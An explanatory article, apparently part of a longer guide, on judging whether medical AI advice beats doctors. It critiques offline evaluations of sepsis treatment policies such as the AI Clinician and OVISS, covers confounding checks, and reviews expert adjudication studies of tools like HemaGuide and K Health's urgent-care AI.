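Under monotonicity, the 25% is the risk among the 100 people whom only the lenient judges would release. To apply it to all defendants, the analyst must assume that a person's hidden risk is unrelated to how much that person's chance of release depends on the judge. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong. Judges may agree about defendants who are obviously safe or obviously dangerous and disagree mainly about those in between, whose risk may differ from the average.

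Some earlier work fills the remaining gap by assuming that if several decision makers consistently reject a type of case, they are right to do so. This assumption may be reasonable for training a model on incomplete data, but using it to judge an AI against experts is close to circular, because it rules out in advance the AI being right where all the experts are wrong.

Missing outcomes matter less if one algorithm beats another whatever those outcomes were. Liu and colleagues study algorithms that differ in how accurate they are for two groups of people and in how equally they treat them. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other could improve on it in one of these respects without being worse in another. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they give a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put an algorithm already in use on the frontier. If none would, they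 construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They do this without assuming anything about how people were selected. If the recorded features explain all of the selection, they can estimate the frontier itself by reweighting. The October 2026 draft is preliminary and compares algorithms with each other, not with people. Still, a court or bank could use its result to reject an algorithm without first working out how good it is.

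### Doctors who operate more often

Hospitals can use the same idea for treatments. Suppose another hospital randomly assigns hard patients to two groups of surgeons. The first group operates on 50 of every 100 patients assigned to it, and the second on 30. Mortality among all assigned patients is 32% in the first group and 30% in the second. The first group does 20 more operations per 100 patients and has 2 more deaths, so surgery seems to raise the risk of death by 2/20, or 10 percentage points, for the patients the two groups would treat differently. If the AI in shadow mode recommended surgery for these patients, the hospital would have some evidence that the advice was bad, even if no one had recorded frailty.

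The calculation needs monotonicity, and it also needs the surgeon to affect the patient only through the choice between surgery and drugs. This second condition is harder to satisfy in a hospital than in a bail court, where a release reveals the same information whoever orders it. Surgeons who operate often may also be more skilled or monitor their patients more closely afterwards, and the comparison would then mix the effect of surgery with the effect of the surgeon. Hospitals also tend to send difficult patients to particular specialists, so a rota that assigns whoever is on duty gives better evidence than a referral system. The comparison would also need more than 1,000 hard patients in each group, because at that size the sampling error on the difference in mortality would be about 4 percentage points either way, twice the difference itself.

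Differences between surgeons also cannot help with patients none of them would operate on, such as the frail patients in the original hospital, who accounted for all of the AI's extra deaths.

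## Evidence from treatment advice in intensive care

Some of the best-known claims that an AI would treat patients better than their doctors come from intensive care. The researchers who made them used hospital records from earlier years rather than running their software alongside doctors. They compared what a learned policy would have recommended with what the doctors had done. Such records have the same structure as a shadow-mode log, because every outcome follows from the doctors' treatment, even where the AI would have chosen another. But they are weaker evidence than a shadow-mode log, because recommendations computed years later can draw on information the doctors didn't have yet, and researchers can try hundreds of policies before reporting one.

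### The AI Clinician

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London and their partners introduced the AI Clinician, which advised on intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. They divided the dose of each into five levels, including zero, so the AI chose among 25 combinations every four hours. They developed it on 17,083 admissions to a teaching hospital in Boston and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units.

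The AI recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test data were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the AI's policy. On a scale from −100 for death to 100 for survival, the AI's median score, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. The researchers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched the AI's advice.

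A score of 84.5 means little until someone converts it into deaths. Gottesman and colleagues give an approximate formula for scores of this kind:

score ≈ (discount factor)^(number of steps) × 100 × (1 − 2 × mortality)

The discount factor of 0.99 makes later outcomes count slightly less. Without discounting, a score of 84.5 would correspond to a mortality of just under 8%. For patients followed for the full three days, or 18 steps, the score could hardly get above 84 even if nobody died. The estimate therefore implies a mortality between zero and 8% in a group of patients of whom 16.4% died in hospital. It seems much more likely that the estimate overstates the benefit, because halving deaths, or better, by changing the doses of two standard treatments would be astonishing. The researchers wrote that attempts to develop new treatments for sepsis had uniformly failed for 10 to 15 years.

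The weights are one possible explanation. To avoid discarding every patient whose doctors disagreed with the AI even once, the researchers assumed that the AI would follow its first choice 99% of the time and pick one of the other 24 combinations otherwise. But other things being equal, a single disagreement still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400 (0.99 divided by 0.01/24), so patients whose doctors agreed with the AI throughout dominate the result.

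Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out an odd result in the original publication. The developers had built 500 versions of their model, and for most of them a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues attributed this to the reweighting. If the AI disagrees with the doctors mainly on the sickest patients, those patients hardly count in the AI's estimate, while their deaths count in full against the doctors. The weights should correct for this, but only if the AI and the doctors agreed on enough very sick patients.

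They also rebuilt the AI Clinician on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. The best version scored about 40, equivalent to a mortality of roughly 30% in a group where 40% had died. But in the one patient history they show in detail, it recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below the usual target. This is weaker evidence than the no-drug result because the rebuilt version used hourly steps and sicker patients, and a single history can't show how often the original would have done the same.

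Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same tendency in their learned policies, which often recommended minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment, and many of them die. Because the algorithm has almost no record of what happens without treatment, minimal treatment can look better than the aggressive treatment that so often precedes death. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-authored that study, so they knew the dangers. The developers restricted their AI to treatments that doctors gave fairly often, which guards against the most extreme advice.

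The policies were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and trained a policy, then repeated this with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. Any one of these policies could have gone into a shadow-mode trial as "the AI", and a favourable estimate for one would have been weak evidence about the others.

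### Mortality and the distance from the recommended dose

The AI Clinician's other main evidence was a pair of plots, one for fluids and one for vasopressors. Each shows mortality against the dose a patient received minus the dose the AI recommended, averaged over the stay. Both curves are U-shaped, with mortality lowest near zero and rising as the difference grows in either direction. Larger departures from the AI's advice therefore appear to cause more deaths.

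Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plots for a policy they had learned from the sepsis records and got the same U-shaped curve. They also got U-shaped curves for two policies that no doctor would follow, one that chose treatments at random and one that never gave any. For vasopressors, the three policies' curves were too similar to tell the policies apart.

The policy of never treating always recommends a dose of zero, so the distance from the recommendation is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with distance. The patients whose treatment matched the advice are the ones who were well enough to need no drug.

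The learned and random policies look similar because of how the researchers grouped the doses. Most patients who receive these drugs receive little, and a few receive a great deal. When researchers divide the doses into quarters with equal numbers of patients, the typical dose in each of the lower three quarters is tiny on the scale of the plot. Unless a policy recommends the dose for the top quarter, its advice is close to zero, and the curve again mostly shows how much drug the patient received. The other arm of the U, where the policy recommends much more than the patient received, has a similar cause if the policy reserves its largest doses for the sickest patients. A big gap in either direction then requires a large dose, either given or recommended, and large doses go with severe illness.

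This plot makes the same comparison as the invented hospital example, between cases where doctors agreed with the AI and cases where they disagreed, but it measures how far apart they were instead of only whether they agreed. Confounding by difficulty produces a gradient as easily as it produces a gap between two death rates, though the U looks more persuasive because its gradient seems steady. Anyone who receives such a plot from a vendor should ask for the same plot for a random policy and for a policy of doing nothing.

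### When to start vasopressin

The most careful study of this type, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), appeared seven years later and examined a much narrower decision. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stays dangerously low, first receive the vasopressor norepinephrine. Doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but guidelines contain little detail on exactly when. The researchers trained a policy to decide each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin.

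The records covered 14,453 patients. The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and kept another 628 from the same hospitals for a first check. The main test used 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals:

| At the start of vasopressin | Doctors | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on the drug | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
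| Median norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Median blood lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule would have given vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients as the doctors did, and to patients who were less ill. Weighted importance sampling estimated its average reward at 31 points above the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52), but in the small Californian check the interval was −48 to 129. The main result came from a regression, in which the adjusted odds of death in hospital were lower for hours when the doctors had acted as the rule advised (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91).

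An odds ratio for agreement is not a policy value. In OVISS the distinction matters a great deal, because the doctors rarely followed the rule from beginning to end. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule advised vasopressin and the doctors did start it, only 338 (14%) received it in the hour the rule chose. If those patients all belong to the group of 10,217, the other cases follow by subtraction:

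| Rule | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Started in the same hour | 338 |
| Start | Started in a different hour | 2,024 |
| Start | Never started | 6,522 |
| Never start | Started | 824 |
| Never start | Never started | 509 |

The doctors' decisions matched the rule throughout for only 847 patients, or about 8%. The regression could still use every patient because it counted agreement hour by hour. If doctors waited until the tenth hour when the rule recommended the fourth, the first three hours still counted as agreement. The 0.81 therefore describes hours in which doctors happened to do what the rule recommended. It does not estimate how many patients would survive if a hospital followed the rule for all of them. The reweighted estimate addresses that question, but with far less usable data.

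The rule may have recommended vasopressin so often because it could recommend no other treatment. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation much more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more help, but ventilation was the only help it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the policy could also choose fluids and vasopressors. The OVISS rule likewise covered a single treatment, which it recommended for 87% of patients.

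### Testing the result for hidden differences

Kalimouttou and colleagues did more to check for confounding than most researchers in this field. They weighted the regression for patients' changing conditions, calculated an E-value, added hospital and unit features, and ran two negative controls.

The E-value was 1.46. Calculating it requires converting the odds ratio of 0.81 to an approximate risk ratio, because about 41% of the patients in the main test died. The square root of 0.81 gives a risk ratio of 0.90, whose reciprocal is 1.11, and 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46. The same calculation for 0.91, the confidence limit closer to 1, gives only about 1.27.

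The study describes the 1.46 as the strength of a factor that raises both mortality and the chance of following the rule. Such a factor would hide a benefit, though. A false benefit would require a factor associated with both departures from the rule and death. Slow treatment of the original infection, such as a delay in draining an abscess, could be one. Suppose such delays were 1.5 times as common where doctors departed from the rule and raised the risk of death by half. They could then distort the risk ratio by a factor of at most 1.125, slightly more than the whole association, and only if every patient whose doctors departed from the rule had a delay. If 30% of those patients and 20% of the others had delays, the factor would be about 1.05, less than half of the association. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that the records did not include the source of infection or the time when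 doctors brought it under control, so nobody can tell how much of the association such delays explain.

The first negative control used as its outcome whether a death fell in an odd- or even-numbered hour. Agreement with the rule was not clearly linked to this outcome (odds ratio 1.17, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.44). This is a reasonable check for faults in the software or the statistics, but it can hardly detect confounding by difficulty. How sick a patient is affects the chance of death but not whether the hour of death is odd or even, so the control would show no link however badly severity had distorted the main result.

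In the second, more demanding control, the researchers replaced the learned rule with an arbitrary one that started vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. They again found no benefit from agreement (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). So, unlike in the U-shaped plots, agreement does not make every rule look good here. The learned rule starts vasopressin in most patients at around four hours. If early vasopressin helped patients in general, the two-hour rule should also have shown some benefit. Any real advantage in OVISS must therefore come from choosing the right patients and the right hour.

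The result for kidney support also deserves some suspicion. Agreement with the rule was associated with less than half the odds of needing dialysis or similar treatment (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). Fewer than 1,500 patients in the main test began such treatment after shock set in. If each of them counted once, the interval could be no narrower than about 0.42 to 0.52, and the weighting should widen it further. The regression may have counted many hours from the same patient as separate evidence. The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the randomised trials of vasopressin, which found little improvement in kidney function, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review written by intensive care doctors in May 2025. Agreement was not associated with mechanical ventilation (odds ratio 1.00), so the analysis did not favour the rule on every outcome.

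### Small changes that removed the benefit

The main result survived some changes to the analysis. Agreement still looked beneficial among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin. Where the rule advised against the drug throughout, or where doctors had already started it within 12 hours, there was no clear effect either way. Other changes mattered more:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death with agreement |
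|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Adding hospital and unit features, Pittsburgh hospitals only | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not significant |
| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | Not significant |

A different discount factor changes what the policy is trying to achieve, so some change in the results is expected. At 0.99, a death 24 hours away counts for 79% of an immediate one. At 0.95 it counts for 29%, so the policy gives less weight to later outcomes and will choose different treatments. The failure with two-hour steps is harder to justify, because the choice between one-hour and two-hour steps has no medical basis. The two-hour version should have found the benefit too, unless the benefit depends on starting the drug in exactly the right hour, which a real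 ward could easily miss.

The weights in the reward matter because somebody had to make them up. According to The Bottom Line, the reward deducted 20 points for death and added 1 for each hour of survival, with further points for improvements such as lower lactate or less organ failure. On survival points alone, a patient who recovered enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours would score the same as one who died after 44. The reviewer, Hrishee Vaidya, calls the values seemingly arbitrary and objects that counting improvements several hours ahead may reward the same improvement twice. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, add that small rewards repeated every hour can outweigh the penalty for death, and they want a version of the reward that prevents this.

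### The case for the rule and the case against it

Kalimouttou and colleagues offer biological reasons why the rule might work. Patients in septic shock often lack natural vasopressin. Giving vasopressin may help the kidneys filter blood, and it reduces the need for norepinephrine, which can disturb the heart's rhythm at high doses. The rule might also give more weight than doctors do to subtle signs in the same data. But they also note that early vasopressin may just be a sign of attentive staff, and that confounding may have obscured the true effect. They call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

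The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine published a commentary on OVISS by two members of one of its sections. The commentary, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), calls the study "outstanding and well-designed" and presents it as support for a 2023 analysis that linked lower mortality to starting vasopressin at norepinephrine doses below 0.25 µg/kg/min. That support is weaker than it sounds because the earlier analysis was also retrospective and the two studies used overlapping records, so they could share the same unrecorded differences. The 2023 analysis used an older and a newer version of the Boston database that supplied 3,056 of the patients in OVISS.

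Critics focus on how much the rule differed from ordinary practice. The Bottom Line points out that the training method could select, without penalty, actions that doctors had never taken in a given situation. When the rule and the doctors seldom agree, a few patients also get very large weights in the estimate. The researchers capped these weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. Vaidya would like to know how many they capped.

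The study compared its learned rule with three simple ones, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L or norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min. Following the simple rules was associated with higher mortality. Murray and colleagues object that all three start the drug later than current guidelines and evidence suggest, and propose thresholds of 2 mmol/L, 0.25 µg/kg/min or six hours instead. Patients who receive vasopressin because their lactate has passed 4 mmol/L are also very ill by then, so following a late rule may look harmful because of how sick those patients already were. A rule that starts the drug early could likewise look better than it is because patients treated early are less ill.

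In pooled results from randomised trials, the risk of death with vasopressin or similar drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them (interval 0.87 to 1.04). Murray and colleagues conclude that OVISS found a larger benefit than expected and that readers should be cautious. But on the same scale the OVISS result is about 0.90, which lies inside that interval. The trials also tested the drug itself rather than a rule for when to give it. Their results give no reason to expect the benefit OVISS found, but they don't contradict it.

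Two randomised trials compare thresholds for starting vasopressin. MediFind's *Clinical Decision Support Assistance to Randomize Patients* describes a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic that began in April 2025 and aimed for 300 patients. An alert in the medical record prompts doctors to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 10 to 20 or 20 to 35 micrograms per minute. For a patient weighing 80 kilograms, those ranges are about 0.13 to 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.44 µg/kg/min, so the lower one includes the OVISS rule's dose (0.20) and the higher one includes the doctors' (0.37). According to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, the record system does the randomising. Veeva's *vasopressin for septic shock pragmatic trial* lists the second trial, which compares a lower and a higher threshold at 13 locations and leaves doctors free to depart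 from the recommended strategy.

Neither trial tests the OVISS rule, because both compare fixed thresholds, whereas the rule weighs 14 changing measurements for each patient. If earlier vasopressin turns out to save lives, the rule's general preference for starting it earlier will look right, but a hospital could get that benefit by changing its guidelines. If it doesn't, the case for the rule will depend entirely on its ability to identify which patients should get vasopressin earlier.

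### Cutting time into steps

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* notes that most learned policies for sepsis have used four-hour steps. Vasopressors, however, work almost at once. Jeter and colleagues describe how a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one step. The average pressure for those four hours may be normal, so the record can appear to show a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient who didn't need one, followed by a good outcome. A policy trained on such records could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

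Shorter time steps make this less likely but do not rule it out. Kalimouttou and colleagues averaged the measurements within each hour, so if a nurse started the drug ten minutes into the hour, that hour's average would mostly reflect the patient's condition after the drug was started. Analysts can reduce the problem by using only measurements from before the decision. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention an adjustment for such lags but did not test other versions of it.

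*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a simulated trial to test policies trained on regular time steps in a ward where decisions come at irregular times. The policies performed poorly under these conditions. Standard retrospective checks could not detect the weakness when the test records had the same regular steps as the training records, because both then contained the same distortion. The paper warns that over-optimistic evaluations could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too soon. Shadow mode has an advantage here if the software runs on the live record and stores the time of each recommendation, because it then has to handle late laboratory results and irregularly timed decisions before anyone relies on it.

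### When doctors stop trying to prolong life

Doctors and the AI may also disagree because their goals differ. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) examines cases where doctors withdraw vasopressors because a patient has moved to comfort care. Guidelines call for more vasopressor as shock worsens, but the move to comfort care cuts the dose to zero in some of the sickest patients. The records don't label this change of goal. Withdrawal of life support can be common, with studies putting the share of intensive care deaths that follow it anywhere from 0% to 84%. A policy trained on these records may also withdraw vasopressors from patients whom doctors are still trying to save.

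It distorts the comparison with the doctors as well. If a dying patient's family asks for comfort care, the doctors may stop the vasopressor while the AI in shadow mode keeps recommending it. The log then records a disagreement followed by a death. Enough of these cases would make departing from the AI's advice appear to increase deaths, even though the doctors were following the family's wishes.

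The AI Clinician's developers tried to remove such patients. They excluded anyone who had received vasopressors, was no longer on them when the data ended, and died within 24 hours. The rule is a sensible rough guess, but it uses the outcome to decide whom to include, and it can remove only patients who died. A hospital running a live trial can do better by asking staff to record the goal of care, and when it changed, with each decision.

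### A gain that came from how ill patients already were

A high E-value would not have settled the matter for OVISS. In Rhee's stroke registry, the apparent advantage of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, far above the 1.46 for vasopressin, yet it did not persist after subtracting a forecast made before treatment. According to Rhee, this is because an E-value concerns unrecorded factors. Stroke severity was recorded in the registry, and it affected the estimate through the outcome, because disability after three months depends heavily on severity. Features from before treatment explained about 70% of the variation in that disability.

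There is also a simpler reason to distrust the 18.37. Rhee obtained the risk ratio for the formula from the gain divided by its standard error:

risk ratio = e^(gain / standard error)

That ratio measures how consistent the gain was when Rhee repeated the analysis on different parts of the data, not how large it was. A gain of 0.0101 is about 6% of one level on the seven-level disability scale, yet it produced a risk ratio of more than 9. This formula gives even a tiny effect an enormous E-value if the estimate is steady enough, so readers should check how a risk ratio was calculated before they are reassured by the E-value.

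The pattern held when Rhee looked at disability after a year in 35,744 patients, where an advantage of 0.0133 became −0.0004. These patients came from the same registry, so this is not independent confirmation. A direct analysis of second strokes, which the drugs are supposed to prevent, also found no significant reduction. Rhee estimates that the subtraction may also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but that alone would have left roughly 0.0074 of the original 0.0101, not 0.0025. Kalimouttou and colleagues also trained their rule on raw outcomes such as survival and organ failure, so the same subtraction would be a useful test of it.

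### Checking the weights and the hard cases

Statisticians who compare treatments in ordinary medical records usually check covariate balance, which means checking whether the reweighted group that received a treatment resembles the whole population in traits such as age, blood pressure and lactate. In the invented hospital, hard patients make up about 10% of the agreement cases before weighting and 20% afterwards. The share in the whole hospital is also 20%, so the weights pass this check. If the weighted share had been 14%, the analyst would have known that the propensities were wrong without looking at any outcomes.

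*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) notes that researchers rarely make this check when they evaluate learned policies, and applies it to work on sepsis treatment. It ends by proposing that researchers look for alternatives to learning policies. The check takes very little work and should be routine. It works only for recorded features, so it would not have revealed the hospital's problem with frailty.

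Evaluations also tend to report one average for all patients, although disagreement matters most in difficult cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used weighted importance sampling to estimate the difference between an AI's policy and the doctors', first for 6,928 patients and then separately for those with complex illness. It defined complexity by four criteria based on how physicians see it, and placed a patient in a complex group if a criterion held in at least 20% of the time steps.

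Splitting the results this way is a good idea, but the definition of a complex patient has a weakness. Most of a patient's time steps come after treatment has begun, so a patient may count as complex because the treatment went badly, and patients whom good treatment quickly stabilised may be left out of the group. Grading difficulty using only data recorded before the first decision would avoid this.

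## Having experts judge the disagreements

A log can't contain the outcome of an action nobody took, but a hospital can ask experienced doctors which of two recommendations they think is better. Researchers call this adjudication. Many trials use a simpler method, in which the human decision counts as correct and the AI's score is the share of cases where it agreed.

### Why agreement cannot show that the AI is better

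*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of this simpler kind at Heidelberg University Hospital. The system, HemaGuide, uses a language model to recommend treatments for blood cancers. For a month it processed each patient's documents the day before the tumour board met, and the board decided without seeing its recommendations.

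There were 92 consecutive cases that month, and the researchers could use 64 of them. Two haematologists compared HemaGuide's recommendation with the board's on a ten-point scale, with up to four points for the drugs, two for the aim of treatment and four for dosing and risks. Eight points or more counted as agreement. HemaGuide agreed with the board in 53 of the 64 cases, or 82.8%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 90%.

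This score counts all 11 disagreements against HemaGuide, even if HemaGuide was right and the board was wrong every time. Like the AUC of the Toronto kidney model, it treats the humans' choice as correct, so the AI can at best tie with them. An AI that made better decisions than the humans would score lower than one that copied them perfectly.

The scoring rule also affects the result. A recommendation that got half marks for the drugs and full marks for everything else would count as agreement. But four of the 11 disagreements were about a different drug regimen that the guidelines also allow, so neither side was necessarily wrong. The researchers left out cases with too little diagnostic information, cases that were mainly demonstrations of scans, and cases in which the board simply recommended a clinical trial. That last exclusion depends on what the board decided, and it is safer to choose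 exclusions that someone could apply before the humans decide.

HemaGuide was also especially likely to agree with the Heidelberg board because it looks up similar patients among more than 2,000 of the hospital's earlier cases. It did about as well on 555 cases from a Munich hospital (81.8%), so it wasn't only copying Heidelberg's habits. But a system that draws on past board decisions will tend to repeat mistakes that boards commonly make.

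Agreement is still worth measuring because a low rate is a warning. The underlying language model, without the guidelines and past cases, matched the board in none of 15 test cases, while the full system matched it in 13. Zoller and colleagues acknowledge that tumour boards differ from one another and that few data link their recommendations to patient outcomes. They want independent experts to adjudicate future trials.

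### How to run an adjudication

Judges score both the human's decision and the AI's. Cases where the two agree don't affect the difference between their scores, so the judges should spend most of their time on the disagreements. If there are too many to read, the hospital can draw a random sample that includes a larger share of the serious cases, then weight the results to match the full log. The judges should also read a few agreement cases to check that the human and the AI really did agree.

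The judges shouldn't know which recommendation came from the AI. Removing the label isn't enough if a chatbot writes tidy paragraphs and a doctor writes abbreviations. Popescu, Jidveian-Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer*, dealt with this by putting everything under the same seven headings. For each of 27 patients in Bucharest, the judges read the treatment the patient had received and the recommendations of four chatbots, in random order.

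However, matching the style can change the content. The doctors' notes had nothing under three of the headings, such as acceptable alternatives, so a senior oncologist filled them in afterwards. The judges were therefore partly scoring text written after the patient was treated. A shadow-mode trial can avoid this by having doctors complete the same short form as the AI at the time of each decision. Researchers can also ask the judges to guess which recommendation came from the AI, to check whether the blinding worked.

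The judges shouldn't know the outcome either. Only the doctor's choice was carried out, so only that choice has an outcome. If the patient died, a judge who knows this may look harder for faults in the doctor's choice than in the AI's. The case file should therefore stop at the moment of decision.

Each case needs at least two judges who score it independently, and the trial should report how often they differ. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

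kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In Bucharest the two judges gave identical scores to 61.5% of the recommendations and were within one point on 93.3%, yet kappa was only 0.26, even in a version that counts near misses as partial agreement. Popescu and colleagues attribute this to the judges giving nearly everything high marks, which makes agreement by chance likely. That explains only part of the low kappa, which could still have reached 0.52 with scores so bunched together.

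The high marks also made it hard to tell the sources apart. On a five-point scale, the first judge gave the real treatments an average of 4.52 and the chatbots between 4.37 and 4.48. With 27 patients, scores this close can't show that the chatbots were as good as the doctors. The results do support scoring the humans too, because the only recommendation that both judges flagged as potentially unsafe was a treatment that a patient had actually received. A trial that used the real treatment as its standard would have marked any chatbot wrong for avoiding it.

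### The urgent care study

The best-known adjudication that favoured an AI comes from Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online clinic that the Los Angeles health system Cedars-Sinai runs with the company K Health. Patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat. K Health's AI uses their answers and medical records to suggest diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a doctor then sees the patient by video. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) studied 461 visits from the summer of 2024. The AI's recommendations fully matched the doctor's in 56.8% of them.

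Four experienced doctors served as judges. They reviewed all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the 262 agreement cases, which the researchers then weighted to stand for all 262:

| Rating | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI scored higher in 20.8% of all visits and the doctor in 11.3%. If the scores differed only where the recommendations did, the AI was better in about 48% of the disagreements, the doctor was better in 26%, and they tied in the rest. Unlike an agreement rate, this comparison could have favoured either the AI or the doctor.

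Urinary symptoms accounted for about a fifth of the visits but nearly two thirds of the AI's net advantage. The doctors' typical faults in these cases included treating recurrent infections without ordering a urine test and culture. For respiratory symptoms, the most common reason for a visit, the AI was better in 15.9% of cases and the doctor in 11.7%. The judges' instructions defined optimal care partly as following guidelines, and K Health had built guideline-based rules into its AI. That standard may be sensible for a bladder infection, but it favours software that applies guidelines consistently.

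The judges knew which recommendation was the AI's, because the two came in different formats. In 114 of the 199 cases where the AI and the doctor disagreed, the first two judges differed by more than one level in rating either the AI or the doctor, which required a third judge to join. The reported kappa of 0.756 overstates how well the judges agreed independently, because Zeltzer and colleagues calculated it from the final scores, which the judges recorded after discussing the difficult cases together.

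The sample favoured the AI as well. It covered only symptom groups for which earlier work had found the AI accurate. It also left out 133 visits, about a fifth of the otherwise suitable visits with complete records, in which the AI had low confidence about whether the patient needed an emergency department and gave no other advice. A clinic could use the AI only when its confidence is high, but the result then applies only to those cases.

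The study also wasn't a silent trial, because doctors could see the AI's advice by scrolling down. Nobody knows how often they did, so the study compares the AI alone with a mixture of unaided doctors and doctors who had seen its advice. Zeltzer and colleagues consider their estimate of the AI's potential conservative for this reason. Doctors who adopted good advice would indeed have narrowed the gap, but that doesn't offset the lack of blinding.

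K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped extract and analyse the data and conduct the adjudication. The academic researchers designed the study and kept control of its interpretation. The study is fair evidence that the AI followed guidelines more consistently than these doctors when it was confident, but weak evidence that patients would have been healthier, because the researchers did not follow them up.

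### A randomised, blinded review

Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, solved the blinding problem better. They trained a model on primary care visits by people aged 65 and over to predict which diagnoses and orders, such as blood tests and scans, clinicians would record. Ten clinicians then reviewed 799 later visits. For each visit, a computer randomly chose whether to show them the real clinician's list, the model's list, or one from a second version of the model, tuned on clinicians whom colleagues had nominated as good diagnosticians. The reviewers didn't know which list they were seeing. They marked every item they disagreed with and added anything missing.

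The researchers had decided in advance to call the model equivalent to the clinicians if the average number of faults per visit differed by less than one:

| Faults per visit | Extra faults in the model's list (90% interval) | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.31 (0.09 to 0.53) | Yes |
| Orders | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) | No |

The model's diagnoses counted as equivalent even though the reviewers found slightly more fault with them than with the clinicians' (the interval for the difference excludes zero). The margin of one was also wide, given that a typical list had four diagnoses and the reviewers typically found one fault with it. The visits were a random sample rather than a sample of disagreements, so many of the model's lists probably resembled the clinicians' own, which makes equivalence easier to show.

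The model did poorly on orders partly because it usually listed six and the clinicians four, which gave reviewers more to object to. It still failed when the researchers counted the share of faulty items instead of the number. Some objections may have been about which of two equally good tests to order.

The review gives a far more trustworthy comparison than the urgent care study, but its result is less favorable to the AI. The two results don't conflict, because the studies tested different systems on different tasks, and Streiffer and colleagues trained their model to imitate clinicians rather than improve on them. Their reviewers typically found one fault even with a real clinician's diagnoses, which provides a baseline that agreement rates lack.

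### What the judges cannot see

Adjudication measures how well a recommendation matches expert opinion about a written record. In the invented hospital, a panel that couldn't tell who was frail might well side with the AI and recommend surgery in the 120 hard disagreement cases. The judges and the AI usually work from the same record, so they lack the same information, which biases the comparison in the AI's favour.

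The urgent care study partly reversed this, because the judges read a transcript of the video visit, which took place after the AI had made its recommendation. Some patients told the doctor something different from what they had typed in the chat, and the judges could count that against the AI. But the judges couldn't see what the doctor could see on video, such as a bloodshot eye or a coated tongue.

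One remedy is to have doctors write down the reason for each decision when they make it. The judges first score the case from the record alone, then score it again after reading the doctor's reason. If many verdicts change, the record was missing something important. The second score can't be blind, so the trial should report both scores.

Adding more judges can't correct a mistake that the whole profession makes. Before the randomised trial of hormone therapy, a panel relying on the observational studies might well have approved a treatment that turned out to raise the risk of heart disease. Adjudication can show that a panel rates an AI above the average doctor, but if the AI knew more than the panel, the panel would count some of its correct answers as errors.

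### When the patients are real

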